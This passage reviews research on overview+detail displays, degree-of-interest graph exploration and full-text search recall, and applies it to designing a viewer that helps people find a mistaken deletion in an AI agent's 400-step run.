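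The third consideration is how well the display fits the task. Overview+detail did well in the Context task, where the answer was a pattern visible in the overview, and badly in the Search task, where the answer was visible only in the details. Similarly, students who used overview+detail summarized articles better but were slower to find particular facts. Task fit would also explain why rankings are inconsistent across the wider literature. According to Yang and colleagues, people looking for hotels on a map or tracing connections on a circuit board were up to 36% faster with focus+context than with the other two displays. In a different experiment on maps, focus+context came last and overview+detail first.

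*Pointing and beyond* (2007), a study of how people search for a target across several levels of magnification, produced yet another ranking. By the same account, its 12 participants did best with overview+detail, then with a fisheye lens, and worst with pan and zoom. That experiment had only one kind of task and no charts hidden in the cells, which may be why pan and zoom came last in 2007 but first in 2022.

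The 2008 review by Cockburn, Karlson and Bederson doesn't name a winner either. Yang and colleagues summarize it as finding that every approach has a drawback and that overview+detail took more time in some applications. They ran their own experiments because they thought the earlier results were too mixed to yield guidelines for matrices. Someone designing a trace viewer also lacks clear guidelines and would need to run experiments.

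### What people like and what they do well with

Of the 20 students who read articles, 19 preferred overview+detail and one preferred the linear version. Of the 32 people who used the maps, 26 preferred the overview window, saying it helped them navigate and kept them from getting lost. But the same people were no more accurate with the window, and they were slower with it on the Washington map. People in the tree experiment also valued the overview, though it had no measurable effect on their times or errors.

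People sometimes prefer the version they perform best with. In the matrix experiment, pan and zoom was the fastest version overall and also had the best ratings. In the Context task, where overview+detail did well, people rated it well too. But neither ratings nor speed are a reliable guide to the results. In an earlier experiment by Hornbæk, Frøkjær and Hertzum, part of Hornbæk's thesis, 87 people solved 20 problems by looking up information about programming. The time they took had a negligible correlation with the quality of their solutions. The three researchers then looked through three years of papers from the main conference on human-computer interaction and found 19 experiments with complex tasks. In 11 of them, the experimenters measured only one or two of the three things that matter: quality, speed and satisfaction.

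So if a company building a review tool asks reviewers which version they like, they will probably favor the one with an overview, regardless of how it affects the number of faulty steps they miss. Feeling oriented does have some value. People without an overview in the tree experiment found the work more tiring, and a tired reviewer may stop early. But a reviewer can feel oriented in the tidying run without having seen step 287.

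### An overview on the screen and an overview at the start

Most of these experiments tested whether it helps to have an overview available while working, so they provide little evidence on whether the overview should come first. In the map experiment, every task began with the whole state on the screen, with or without the overview window. The people without the window still followed the mantra, since they saw the whole map, zoomed in and read the details, and they were the faster group on the Washington map. Their result is evidence against keeping a second view on the screen, but not against seeing the whole first.

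In the matrix experiment, people similarly started from the whole grid and then enlarged parts of it. In the tree experiment, according to the draft, the researchers trained people to begin by drawing a long box around the path between two colored nodes, so they also worked from the larger picture inward. Even the linear version of the articles began with an overview, the abstract. An agent's trace, however, usually opens with the task and the agent's first action, and any summary comes at the end.

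Only the fisheye version changed what readers saw first. It also kept the details folded afterwards unless the reader opened them, so its readers' faster reading and poorer recall could come from the opening view, the folding or both. An experiment on order would have to give every reviewer the same trace, summary and search box, and vary only which one they see first. It could include a group that reads some of the steps before seeing the summary. If the summary leads people to neglect what it leaves out, as the fisheye seems to have done, this group should catch more of the faults that the summary omits. The group might also waste a lot of time on steps that the summary would have shown to be harmless.

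In nearly all the tasks, people knew what they were looking for, whether an airport, a peak value or the answer to a printed question. The exception was the unexpected questions, which came after people had finished reading. No experiment required people to decide whether anything was wrong, so none could measure false alarms or missed faults.

These experiments also provide little evidence about mistakes, because their designers kept the tasks easy enough for most people to succeed and then compared the times. In the matrix experiment, average accuracy was 98.7% for Locate and 93.0% for Search. In the tree experiment it was about 95%, and according to the draft, the researchers excluded two people who had made four or more errors because they wanted to measure successful performance. That is a sensible rule for timing a display, but someone choosing a tool to catch a deleted directory would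 especially want to know about the people who got answers wrong.

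## How search, show context, expand on demand works

In nearly all of those experiments, people started with a view of the whole. *Search, Show Context, Expand on Demand* (van Ham and Perer, 2009) describes a program that never shows the whole. It is for exploring graphs, which are collections of items joined by links, such as court decisions that cite one another. The user searches and picks a result. The program then draws that item with a few related items around it, and adds more wherever the user clicks. A program can turn an agent run into a graph by linking each step to the next one and to any other step that touches the same file.

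### Two arguments against the overview

The main argument of "Search, Show Context, Expand on Demand" is that the general shape of a graph helps some users but is of little use to others. A social scientist may be looking for cliques in a social network, and a software architect may want to see how a program divides into parts. But a fraud analyst wants to know how one suspicious bank account connects to others, and a programmer about to change a piece of code wants to know what depends on it.

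The other argument is practical. Analysts often share one collection on a central server, and it is too big to copy to each of their machines. Privacy rules may keep even the software's designers from seeing all the data, so they can't prepare an overview in advance. Van Ham and Perer add that a drawing of a very large graph is often too cluttered for people to follow a single link. Grouping items into clusters reduces the clutter, but people often can't tell what a cluster means.

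The practical argument is weak for agent runs, because a run of 400 or even 4,000 steps fits on any laptop and the reviewer normally has the whole trace. The argument about what people want applies better, since a reviewer hunting for a bad step also cares about one item and its connections. But the fraud analyst starts from an account that someone has already flagged, whereas the reviewer first has to find the bad step.

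Van Ham and Perer recognized this difficulty and say that earlier work of this kind had largely ignored it. An overview lets people notice good places to start, and without one they have to search. They can type a query, choose a category such as a price range, or select a few items from a simplified picture of all of them, such as a scatterplot. A scatterplot of every item is itself an overview by Shneiderman's standards, so the design omits a picture of all the links but allows other overviews.

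### Furnas's degree of interest

Once the user has picked an item, the program chooses which others to draw by their degree of interest (DOI), a number that estimates how much the user wants to see each one. Furnas introduced the idea in *Generalized Fisheye Views* (1986) after noticing that people know their own surroundings in detail and more distant places only by their landmarks. When he and his colleagues asked people to name ten presidents for the child of a newly arrived immigrant family, they named either great ones, such as Washington and Lincoln, or recent ones, then Carter and Reagan.

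His formula has two parts:

DOI(x | y) = API(x) − D(x, y)

Here y is the focus, the item the user is looking at, and x is any item in the collection. API(x) is the "a priori importance" of x, which doesn't depend on the focus, and D(x, y) is the distance between x and y. To fill a display with n items, a program shows the n with the highest DOI scores. Van Ham and Perer write the formula with a plus sign, DOI(x | y) = API(x) + D(x, y), so their D has to fall as x gets farther from y. It could be minus the number of links between them, for example. Jakobsen and Hornbæk give a more general form, in which DOI is some function of importance and distance, such as a sum.

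Furnas worked out the formula for trees, such as an outline or a company's chain of command. He assumed that items nearer the top matter more, so API(x) is minus the distance from x to the top. An outline of the tidying run is a tree with the run at the top, its phases below and the 400 steps at the bottom. If the reviewer focuses on step 287, that step, its phase and the run each score −2. The other phases and the other steps in that phase score −4. Every step in a different phase, including step 112, scores −6.

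A program that showed everything with a score of −4 or higher would give her the list of phases and all the steps around 287. That would help her find her place in the run, but it would hide step 112 behind the title of its phase, because in a tree the only path between steps 112 and 287 goes through the top.

Furnas tested the tree display on 20 people, using an unfamiliar plant classification. He showed them views of two parts of the file and asked which part came first. With two ordinary 22-line windows, they were right 52% of the time, hardly better than guessing. With one ordinary window and one fisheye view, they were right 64% of the time, and with two fisheye views, 75%. He attributes the gain to the fisheye view showing the structure that the question was about. This is evidence that context helps people work out where they are in a file, but he didn't test whether it helps them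 find anything.

### Adapting the formula to graphs

Van Ham and Perer added a term for the search. What the user typed is a clue to what she cares about, so an item that matches her query should score higher even if she picked a different result. If z is the query and UI stands for "user interest", the formula becomes:

DOI(x | y, z) = API(x) + UI(x, z) + D(x, y)

The program computes API once for the whole collection. It recomputes UI when the user enters a new query, and D when she picks a new focus.

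They also had to deal with isolated peaks, which are very interesting items that lie behind several dull ones in a graph. Furnas's trees have none, because an item never scores higher than the item above it, so the high scorers always form one connected piece. If the program showed every item in a graph above a certain score, the user would get scattered fragments with no visible connection to her focus. If it worked outward from the focus one link at a time, it would find only dull items in that direction and go elsewhere before reaching the interesting one.

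Their solution is diffusion, in which each item passes some of its interest on to its neighbors. The new importance of an item is either its own importance or a fraction δ of the highest new importance among its neighbors, whichever is larger:

API′(x) = max[ API(x), δ · max API′(n) ], where n runs over the neighbors of x

The factor δ is at least 0 and less than 1, and interest spreads farther when δ is higher. The same rule applies to UI. In the full version, the designer can also reduce how much interest passes along links that are less worth following.

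Suppose a court case with an importance of 8 is four citations away from the focus, and every other case, including the focus, has an importance of 0. None of them matches the query. Without diffusion, the three cases along the way score −1, −2 and −3, the same as equally distant unimportant cases in any other direction. If δ is 0.5, their importance rises to 1, 2 and 4, and after subtracting the distance they score 0, 0 and 1. A program working outward from the focus can now follow these higher scores to the important case, which scores 4.

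### Choosing, expanding and hinting

The program needs a connected set of at most S items that includes the focus and has the highest possible total interest. Checking every such set would take too long, so van Ham and Perer use a greedy method, which takes the best item available at each point and never reverses a choice:

1. Put the focus on a list of candidates.
2. Move the candidate with the highest DOI from the list to the display.
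3. Add that item's neighbors to the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the display has S items or the list is empty.

The result is always connected, because an item can become a candidate only after one of its neighbors is on display. It isn't always the best set, since an early choice can take up room that a better group of items needed. Van Ham and Perer give the running time as O(S log S), where S is the number of items on display, so it grows only a little faster than S and does not depend on the size of the whole graph. This assumes that no item has a huge number of neighbors, but a case with 3,600 citations can add 3,600 candidates to the list at once.

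When the user clicks an item to expand it, the program adds only the item's N most interesting hidden neighbors, and each further click adds N more. Without this limit, a click on a heavily cited case could add hundreds of items to the screen.

The scores also help the user decide where to click. The program highlights the directions, usually fewer than five, where expanding would reveal the most interesting hidden items. It draws faint lines from the displayed items toward hidden ones. Lines to the same hidden item point to the same spot, so the user can see that several items share a neighbor before opening it. Each item also shows how many neighbors it has.

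These hints point to some related items that a plain list of search results would omit because they didn't match the query. But they only cover items that are close to those on display and that the formula already scores highly.

### An illustration with step 287

This example applies the method to the tidying run, with invented scores. Each step is linked to the one before it and the one after it. Steps 112 and 287 are also linked, because step 287 read the path from the settings file that step 112 wrote. The reviewer has searched for deletions and picked step 287, so it is the focus. Its importance is 3 because it is a deletion, and its UI is 2 because it matches the query. Step 112 has an importance of 2 because it changed a setting that another step relied on. All other importance and UI scores are 0, each step's D is minus the number of links separating it from step 287, and there is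 no diffusion.

| Step | API | UI | D | DOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 287 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 112 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 286 and 288 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 111, 113, 285 and 289 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

With room for four steps (S = 4), the program starts with 287, which makes 112, 286 and 288 candidates. It takes 112 next because it has the highest score. Steps 111 and 113 then become candidates, but 286 and 288 score higher and take the last two places. The reviewer sees the deletion, the steps on either side of it and the step that wrote the wrong path. A window of four neighboring steps would have missed step 112, as would one that went back 150 steps. With a plain search, she needed a second query, for the path, to find it.

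The display includes step 112 mainly because of its link to step 287. Step 287 has only three neighbors, so a display of four steps would include step 112 even if its importance were 0. Without the link, the two steps would be 175 links apart, step 112 would score −173, and the display would be an ordinary window around the deletion. A trace viewer of this kind therefore depends on a good record of which steps touched which files. If the agent had deleted the directory through a script and the trace didn't record which files the script read, the viewer couldn't link the two steps.

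Importance scores matter more when a step has many neighbors. If 30 steps had read the settings file, the step that changed it would rank ahead of the rest because of its score of 2.

The invented scores also make the method look better than it would be in practice. A real rule couldn't distinguish the mistaken deletion from the other 24, so it would give them all an importance of 3, and the reviewer would still have to pick out step 287 herself. The hints wouldn't help her much either, because the four nearest hidden steps all have the same score.

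### The trial with court cases

Van Ham and Perer tried their program on over 300,000 US federal court cases, including Supreme Court cases, with 3.3 million citations. American courts follow precedent, so lawyers need to know how earlier cases dealt with an issue, but the legal databases of the time made them open related cases one by one. The program gave more importance to Supreme Court cases and to cases with many citations. A case's UI was its score in the text search, and users could change the weight of each term with sliders. On a laptop, the program took about 15 seconds to process a search and up to 3 seconds to choose the cases to show.

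In one of their four scenarios, an analyst searches for "religion AND discrimination" and picks a 1980 case about whether an employee lost his job through discrimination. The display includes three important Supreme Court decisions on discrimination. One of them, *McDonnell Douglas v. Green*, doesn't contain the search terms, and the 1980 case doesn't cite it directly. The program found it through its importance and its position in the graph, much as it found step 112 in the illustration. A drawing of every case within two citations of the 1980 case would have included 2,345 cases.

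In another scenario, an analyst interested in abortion picks the case of a man seeking asylum because of forced abortions in his home country. The display includes a decision about stock manipulation, which seems out of place. Two other abortion cases cite the same decision. By reading them, the analyst works out that the connection is the power of government bodies to interpret the law and set rules retroactively.

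The analyst searches for "American flag" for a different purpose, to get an overview of a small field of law. She gives more weight to the search terms, starts from the case of an employee who refused to wear a flag on his uniform, and asks for 25 cases. Some are about burning or saluting the flag. Others never mention flags but deal with freedom of expression, which the flag cases depend on. So the method can produce an overview, but only of the area around the item the user picked.

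In the last scenario, the analyst searches for "evolution" and picks a recent case. The display shows it seven links away from the cases about evolution and creationism, and it turns out to be about the "evolution of common law". A reviewer could use context in the same way to dismiss a false alarm.

These scenarios are weak evidence that the method works. Van Ham and Perer, who were not lawyers, made them up and had no comparison group using an ordinary legal database. They also had no list of the cases a thorough search should find, so they couldn't measure recall, the share of relevant items that a search returns. They call their evidence anecdotal and recommend long-term field studies with experts. They doubt that an analyst with existing text search tools would have made some of these observations, but they didn't test this. Other researchers ran the user studies that compare starting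 points.

### Weaknesses that van Ham and Perer name

The display shows only the surroundings of one item, so users have trouble telling where they are in the whole collection. Van Ham and Perer suggest labeling the lines at the edge of the display with the distance to well-known cases, as road signs do. In a trace viewer, the labels could give the distance to the start of the run or to the agent's final report.

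They also concede that the program's choices "might seem abstract to the user at times". The program brings in whatever scores highest, so a user looking for a particular citation may not find it. They propose adding an ordinary search for connections to a particular case. This problem could be worse for a reviewer, who may assume that a step missing from the display has no connection to the deletion.

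Heavily cited cases crowd the display. The most cited cases have over 3,600 citations, and many of them concern court procedure, which may be of little legal interest. Van Ham and Perer stopped counting citations toward a case's importance after the first 1,600. In an agent run, the equivalent would be a log file that the agent writes to at every step. It would link each step to all the others and make the distances between them useless, so a designer would have to leave such files out.

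Van Ham and Perer doubt that any one formula would suit every task and subject, and they are deliberately vague about how to choose one. A designer who adapts their method to agent runs therefore has to decide what makes a step important, and their work provides no tested answer.

### Later interest functions

When a program adds several scores together, the user can't tell which one made an item rank high. *A Modular Degree-of-Interest Specification for the Visual Analysis of Large Dynamic Networks* (Abello, Hadlak and colleagues, 2013) addresses this problem with a program that lets her assemble the formula from visible parts. One part might score authors by their number of papers, another might combine two scores, and others might spread a score to neighboring items or to earlier and later years. When she points at an item, the program colors each part of the formula according to the score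 it gave that item, so she can trace a high total to its cause.

They tried this on 22 years of computer science coauthorship records covering 914,492 authors. Their first formula looked for leading authors, people with many papers and many coauthors. From about 2006 on, the display filled up with names such as Wei Wang, which stood for more than 40 people. They then wrote a second formula to detect shared names and subtracted it from the first. It looked for names whose coauthors rarely work with one another and suddenly grow in number.

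If harmless deletions filled her display, a reviewer could do something similar by subtracting the deletions of anything the agent had created during the run. That would remove many of the 24 harmless ones and keep step 287. But she would have to think of that rule, and Abello and colleagues acknowledge that their approach "stands and falls" with the user's ability to define what interests her. They also report no users of the approach other than themselves.

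The crowding problem comes up in banking too, where a large shop connects thousands of customers who have nothing else in common. *GUDIE* (Silva, Aparício and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for fraud analysts, who usually have less than five minutes to decide on a case and spend part of that time adding and removing items by hand. The user scores items and links from 0 to 1, and the method then averages each item's own score with the mean of what its neighbors pass on. Because it uses the mean and not the sum, having many links doesn't raise an item's score.

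Suppose a shop starts with a score of 1, each fraudulent payment passes on 1 and each legitimate payment passes on 0. After one round, the shop's score is 0.55 if 10% of the payments are fraudulent and 0.70 if 40% are. At a given fraud rate, the number of customers doesn't affect the score. In one of Silva and colleagues' examples, the method left out a large shop with a 10% fraud rate, and in another it included one with a 40% rate. They constructed all five of their examples to imitate known patterns and had not yet tested the method on real banking networks or with analysts.

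Other programs change the scores as people use them, which van Ham and Perer had suggested. *Seeing the Forest through the Trees* (2015) describes one whose formula adapts to what the user has been looking at. *Visual Recommendations for Network Navigation* (Crnovrsanin, Liao and colleagues, 2011) describes one that also uses earlier users' choices. It suggests up to eight items to open next, based partly on what those users opened after the current item, much as Amazon recommends products. If several people review the same run, these suggestions could lead each of them to steps the others have already read. But Crnovrsanin and colleagues say their program can also recommend the least explored parts of the data, which would be more useful to a second reviewer. The program keeps an overview of the whole network in a panel beside the local view and marks the suggested items in both.

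The basic idea has since spread to other kinds of data. *Two-point Equidistant Projection and Degree-of-interest Filtering for Smooth Exploration of Geo-referenced Networks* (2024) applies it to maps of linked cities, where the user can weigh a city's population and area against its distance on the map and in the network.

### Growing a tree from one item

Other work changed how the program draws the items after choosing them. Van Ham and Perer admitted that lines in a dense part of their drawings were hard to follow. TreePlus, an earlier program, avoids this by drawing a graph as a tree that grows from an item the user chooses. Its designers ran a controlled study comparing it with an ordinary drawing of the graph. According to Nobre, Streit and Lex in *Juniper*, people did better with TreePlus on most tasks, and most of them preferred it. The study compared two ways of drawing the same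 kind of data, so it is evidence about how to draw links and has no direct bearing on whether a search should come first.

Juniper, which Nobre and colleagues built on the same principle, starts with a query and draws the result as an indented tree with one item per row, beside a table of the items' properties. For the tidying run, the tree would have step 287 at the top and steps 112, 286 and 288 beneath it, and the table could have a column for the path each step touched. The reviewer could read the path in step 112 directly below the one in step 287. Drawing a graph as a tree leaves out some links, so Juniper shows how many each item is missing and draws them when the user selects that item.

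Nobre and colleagues separate focus tasks, which depend on the details of a few items, from overview tasks, which require seeing a large set. They classified five of nine common graph tasks as focus tasks, including finding an item's neighbors and following a path. They say Juniper can't give an overview of a large network, and they consider other techniques better for that. By their definition, tracing a suspicious deletion back to its cause is a focus task. But a reviewer who doesn't yet suspect anything has to look through a large set of steps for something suspicious, which is an overview task.

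## Studies comparing search, details and overview as the starting point

Van Ham and Perer argued for starting with a search but never compared it with starting from an overview. Pirolli, Schank and colleagues at Xerox had made such a comparison 13 years earlier, in *Scatter/Gather Browsing Communicates the Topic Structure of a Very Large Text Collection* (1996). Some people browsed a summary of the collection, and others typed words into a search program.

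### Browsing clusters or typing words

The browsing program, Scatter/Gather, sorted the collection into ten clusters of similar documents. For each cluster it displayed the most frequent words and the titles of the three most typical documents. Users chose the clusters that looked promising, and the program pooled those documents and divided them into ten narrower clusters. After a few rounds, users could read through the titles in a small cluster and save the ones they wanted. This is close to the mantra, since they started with a reduced view of everything and zoomed in by stages. The other program, SimSearch, returned a short list of the documents most similar in wording to the user's query and had no overview.

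The sixteen participants, eight with each program, were mostly Stanford graduate students. Each person looked for documents on six topics in a 2.2-gigabyte collection. Experts had already identified the relevant documents, an average of 46 per topic for the hardest topics and 865 for the easiest.

SimSearch was better for finding documents. Its users saved an average of 10.4 relevant documents per topic, compared with 5.4 for Scatter/Gather users. The Scatter/Gather users saved nothing in 13 of their 48 searches, while the SimSearch users always saved at least one document. Scatter/Gather was also slower. Four of its users also had to rate every cluster, but even the other four, who were told to hurry, took about twice as long as the SimSearch users.

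Hearst and Pedersen (1996) attribute the result to Scatter/Gather users only being able to move through clusters that covered the whole collection, while a search took people straight to a small part of it. They add that a program can combine the two, for example by clustering only the search results. A reviewer of the tidying run could search for deletions and have the program group the 25 results by what the agent removed. The harmless deletions would form a few groups, and survey_2025 would be in a group of its own.

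Scatter/Gather users learned more about what the collection contained. When participants drew trees of its subjects, those who had browsed clusters included more main topics. General subjects such as "law" made up 52% of their topics, compared with 31% for SimSearch users. Their trees were also more alike, with any two sharing 10% of their topics on average, compared with 5% for SimSearch users. But Pirolli and colleagues had no correct tree to compare the drawings with. The Scatter/Gather users may have agreed because they had all learned the program's categories, whether or not those categories were good.

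The participants also wrote search queries for new topics, and the Scatter/Gather users included more words that were not in the topic's description. This matters because searching depends on knowing the right words. The evidence is thin, though, because the study had 16 people and the difference is significant only on a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that browsing can't reduce the number of new words. Pirolli and colleagues also don't report whether the richer queries would have found more documents. They recommend using Scatter/Gather with a search program and considered testing it alone a hard test.

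A summary of an agent run may not give its reader useful search words. Scatter/Gather displayed words from the documents themselves, but a summary might use a phrase such as "cleaned up old data" that appears in none of the run's commands. A list of the commands and paths in the run would be a better source of search words.

### Starting from something already known

People often start from a relevant item they already have, rather than from a search or an overview. Apolo's designers, who built the program for exploring networks such as citations between papers, interviewed six graduate students about how they learned an unfamiliar subject. The students often began with papers they knew, then looked at papers that these cited or that cited them. Apolo's user likewise starts by sorting a few papers into groups, and the program uses the citations to estimate how strongly every other paper belongs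 to each group.

Twelve people with backgrounds in computing or related fields then tried to update a survey of software for building user interfaces, a subject none of them knew. They had 25 minutes to find newer papers on two of its themes. Some used Apolo, which opened with the survey on the screen, and the others used Google Scholar. Two experts judged the papers each group chose, and the Apolo users scored significantly higher.

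The starting point may not explain the result. Apolo contained only about 61,000 papers, all within three citation links of the survey, so its designers had already removed most of the irrelevant papers. Google Scholar's users had to search the whole literature. Apolo also colored papers by their estimated relevance and let people arrange them on the screen. The trial is evidence for the combination of these features, and a fairer test of the starting point would have given both groups the same 61,000 papers.

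One theme was also easier to search for than the other. Both groups did well at finding papers on programs that generate interfaces automatically, because those papers tend to have "automatic" or "model" in the title. Papers on the other theme, tools for prototyping physical devices, had no such words to search for, and the experts accepted few of the papers people found.

A reviewer who knows that the survey_2025 directory has disappeared can likewise start there and follow its connections. Without that knowledge, the reviewer needs another way to find a first item, and an outlier detector could provide one. Facets, the program in *Seeing the Forest through the Trees*, can start from an item that such a detector proposed or one that the user searched for.

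Facets then recommends neighbors partly by how surprising they are. It compares the properties of the items linked to each neighbor with those of the whole collection. For each property, the score ranges from 0 if the two distributions are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. In one example, a film fan looking at *Blade Runner* gets *The Creation of the Humanoids* as the most surprising suggestion, although the usual measures of importance rank it low. In the tidying run, step 287 might stand out if many earlier steps had read files in survey_2025 and few had touched the other things the agent deleted. But ranking by surprise can highlight harmless steps and miss faulty ones that look ordinary.

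The first evidence for Facets was three case studies and measurements of its speed. *Facets*, by Pienta, Kahng and colleagues, also reports a user study in which participants found the program easy to learn and exciting to use. That is evidence that people like it, but not that they find more with it than with a search or an overview.

A view grown from one item can also end up showing little that is specific to that item. Kochtchi, von Landesberger and Biemann (2014), in *Networks of Names*, extracted 47,939 people and organizations from German newspapers and linked those that appeared in the same sentence. When they tried van Ham and Perer's degree-of-interest (DOI) method on this network, searches for Angela Merkel, the German chancellor, and Stefan Raab, a television entertainer, displayed very similar sets of names. Most names in the network are only a few links apart, and frequently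 mentioned politicians and parties score so high that they fill the display whatever the user searches for.

Kochtchi and colleagues solved this by scoring the links between names instead of the names themselves. A link scores higher the more consistently its two names appear together, and Raab's display then showed people closely connected with him. The designer of a trace viewer could check for the same problem by running two unrelated searches and comparing the displays.

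### Starting from the details

*Making Abstraction Concrete* presents the mantra alongside a different order, "Details First, Show Context, Overview Last", which comes from a 2018 paper of that name by Luciani, Burks and colleagues. They built a program for studying simulations of salt spreading from the top of a cylinder of water, where the denser, saltier water forms finger-shaped streams. Each simulation tracks 250,000 points over more than 120 moments, and researchers run it many times because chance affects how the fingers form.

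Luciani and colleagues followed the mantra in an early version of their program, arranging the views from left to right, starting with the overview. But the fluid researcher who worked with them always began with the fingers. They then gave the overview bright colors to draw attention to it, and still none of the researchers who tried that version started there. In the final version, the overview is less prominent.

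The same fluid researcher also looked at how nine colleagues used their normal software. None of them used a view of the whole simulated space in everyday work. They started with particular features, made summaries afterward if they needed them, and then went back to the details.

This shows that experts may skip an overview even when designers put it first. Luciani and colleagues recorded where people started and what they said about the program, but not how accurate they were, so we can't tell whether skipping the overview helped them find more. The experiments with and without an overview showed that people don't always do well with the design they prefer. One of the paper's authors observed the nine colleagues, and there was no formal user study.

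The experts had good reasons for skipping the overview. Many had worked on the same problem for months, so they already had an overall picture. The features they studied were also hard to define, although one expert said that "if you see it, you recognize it immediately". Some faulty steps in agent runs are similar. For example, the person who collected the data in survey_2025 would immediately recognize its deletion as a mistake.

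But the researchers had help finding the details, because Luciani and colleagues' program located the fingers by grouping neighboring points with a high concentration of salt. Without similar help, a reviewer who starts with the details of an agent run has 400 steps and no indication of which to open.

Luciani and colleagues recommend starting with an overview when the user's prior knowledge is not relevant or when each search starts from scratch. This applies to someone opening an unfamiliar agent run. A reviewer who has checked the same nightly job a hundred times is more like the fluid researchers, and could reasonably go straight to the steps that usually cause trouble.

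### Letting a program choose what comes first

The computer scientist Daniel Keim proposed still starting with a view of the data, but having a program analyze the data before drawing it. His revised mantra is "Analyze First; Show the Important; Zoom, Filter and Analyze Further; Details on Demand". *Challenges in Visual Data Analysis*, by Keim, Mansmann and colleagues, supports this approach by arguing that a large data set can have thousands of times more values than a screen has pixels. Data sets keep growing while screens stay about the same size, so an overview of everything has to leave out more and more detail.

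Keim and Schneidewind (2005), in *Scalable Visual Data Exploration*, had already worked on a compact first view that showed each part of the data in more or less detail depending on its importance to the analyst. The revised mantra extends this by having the program further analyze the remaining data as the user zooms and filters.

Keim and colleagues support their approach with examples. One picture, the Growth Matrix, displays an investment fund's performance over about 11,000 time intervals and compares its performance in each with that of 14,000 other funds. The example shows that analysis can fit a comparison requiring 154 million calculated values into one image. It does not show that people make better decisions when they start from such an image than from an ordinary overview or a search.

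The pixel argument doesn't apply directly to an agent run, since a screen can easily hold 400 marks. But the reviewer doesn't have time to read every step carefully, so a program that chose the steps worth reading first would help in much the same way. A program that picked out deletions would still miss step 112, just as a search for deletions does. A wrong choice could also do more harm than an incomplete search result, because the reviewer may take the first screen as the program's judgment of the whole run.

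Keim and colleagues also say that when a program can calculate a good answer, it should do so without an interactive display. If the research group had a list of directories that no agent may delete, a simple check could have caught step 287 without review.

### When searchers don't know the words

The strongest evidence against relying on search comes from a study of documents used in a lawsuit. *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) tested STAIRS, an IBM program that could find any word in a collection of documents. The collection held just under 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, which a company's lawyers needed for its defense.

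The two main defense lawyers wrote 51 requests for information. Two paralegals who knew both the case and the program turned the requests into queries. The lawyers read what came back and could ask for more searching as often as they liked. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that he or she was satisfied, which by the lawyers' own standard meant having found at least 75% of the relevant documents. They considered that share essential to the defense.

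For 40 of the requests, Blair and Maron then estimated how many relevant documents the searches had missed. They took random samples from the parts of the collection that seemed likely to contain more relevant documents. The lawyers judged these documents without knowing that their searches had not found them. On average, the searches had found 20% of the relevant documents, which is a maximum because the samples didn't cover the whole collection. Results for individual requests ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%.

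Recall changed little when the lawyers repeated five of the searches themselves. They averaged 15.2%, compared with 10.7% for the paralegals, and a gap that size could easily be chance with only five requests.

The searches failed because people had written about the same thing in different words. The lawyers wanted everything about an accident, so the queries contained "accident" and some relevant names. Other documents called it an "event", a "problem" or a "difficulty", and people who might have been to blame were especially likely to use such words. The minutes of one meeting about the accident began with "We all know why we're here". Documents written before the accident could explain its causes but didn't mention it.

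In another search, the key phrase was "trap correction". Some documents called the same thing the "wire warp", and others called it the "shunt correction system". Its inventor called it the "Roman circle method", and documents about tests in another city called it the "air truck". Blair and Maron ran out of time after more than 40 hours of searching, and they didn't think they had found every name.

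Some relevant documents never used the general term. Those relevant to "steel quantity", for example, gave the number of girders or beams instead. Searches missed others because of misspellings, such as "guage" for "gauge". For one request, the paralegals had used three key terms, and Blair and Maron later found 26 more that led to relevant documents.

On average, 79% of the documents the searches returned were relevant, and nothing on the screen showed that others were missing. Blair and Maron suspected that the lawyers didn't notice the gaps because they took this high proportion as a sign that the results were complete. But the proportion was only slightly higher, at 85.4%, for requests where the lawyer accepted the first results, and the difference was not significant. Another explanation they give is that people are much better at recognizing information than at recalling it, so the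 lawyers could tell whether a document mattered when they saw it but couldn't list from memory what should have turned up.

The size of the collection made this worse. Many single words returned over 10,000 documents, so searchers added further words that a document also had to contain. Each added word excludes some relevant documents. Blair and Maron illustrate this with invented probabilities. Suppose there is a 0.6 chance that a searcher thinks of a certain word and a 0.7 chance that a relevant document contains it. For a second word, the chances are 0.5 and 0.6. Then the chance of finding a relevant document with both words is

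0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.126

With the first word alone, the chance would be 0.42. With five words and every probability set to 0.7, it falls to 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.028. This calculation assumes that the words occur independently. Documents on the same subject tend to share words, so the real loss should be smaller, but adding words still lowers the chance.

An agent run of 400 steps is small enough to avoid most of the size problem. A search for deletions returns 25 steps, and the reviewer can read them all without narrowing the search. Two earlier studies found full-text search satisfactory, and Blair and Maron accept that finding because the collections had fewer than 760 documents.

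The problem of unknown words remains, but it is milder because commands are more regular than letters. Many deletions in a terminal use the command "rm", but an agent can also delete files with "git clean", a Python function or a copying program set to remove extra files. It can also destroy a file by overwriting it. The reviewer can prepare a list of such commands and reuse it for every run, which the lawyers couldn't do for "air truck". She still can't list in advance the names of scripts that the agent writes itself.

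A miss also matters more when only one step is faulty. The lawyers still found a fifth of the relevant documents, but a reviewer whose search misses the faulty step has found nothing relevant. Blair and Maron point out that recall is the probability that a search returns a given relevant document. If the faulty step were as hard to find as the average relevant document in the lawsuit, her search would miss it four times out of five.

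### What later search methods changed

Blair (1996), in *STAIRS redux*, reports that researchers still frequently cited Blair and Maron's result ten years later. Salton (1986) responded to the practical side of the problem by listing ways to widen a search, such as ignoring word endings or adding synonyms and broader terms. These would help a search for "accident" find "accidents" and "incident". But STAIRS already let users add synonyms, and someone who had never heard of the "Roman circle method" would not have thought to add it.

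Lawyers now often use technology-assisted review, which depends less on the searcher's vocabulary. They mark some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and a program learns from these to rank the rest. This makes use of lawyers' ability to judge documents. Those in Blair and Maron's 1985 study were almost perfectly consistent when shown the same documents again. Lawyers can also estimate what they have missed by sampling the documents that the program rejected, much as Blair and Maron did.

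The method needs examples, though, and a reviewer looking for a single faulty step has none from the current run. She would have to use faulty steps from earlier runs, so the program would be best at finding similar mistakes.

Search by meaning uses a language model to turn each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The search returns the passages whose lists are closest to the query's. SimSearch also compared lists of numbers, but its numbers stood for the words in each document, so it could not match different words with the same meaning. Search by meaning should be able to connect "accident" with "unfortunate situation", but it would have more trouble with "air truck", because nothing in the ordinary meaning of those words suggests a correction system.

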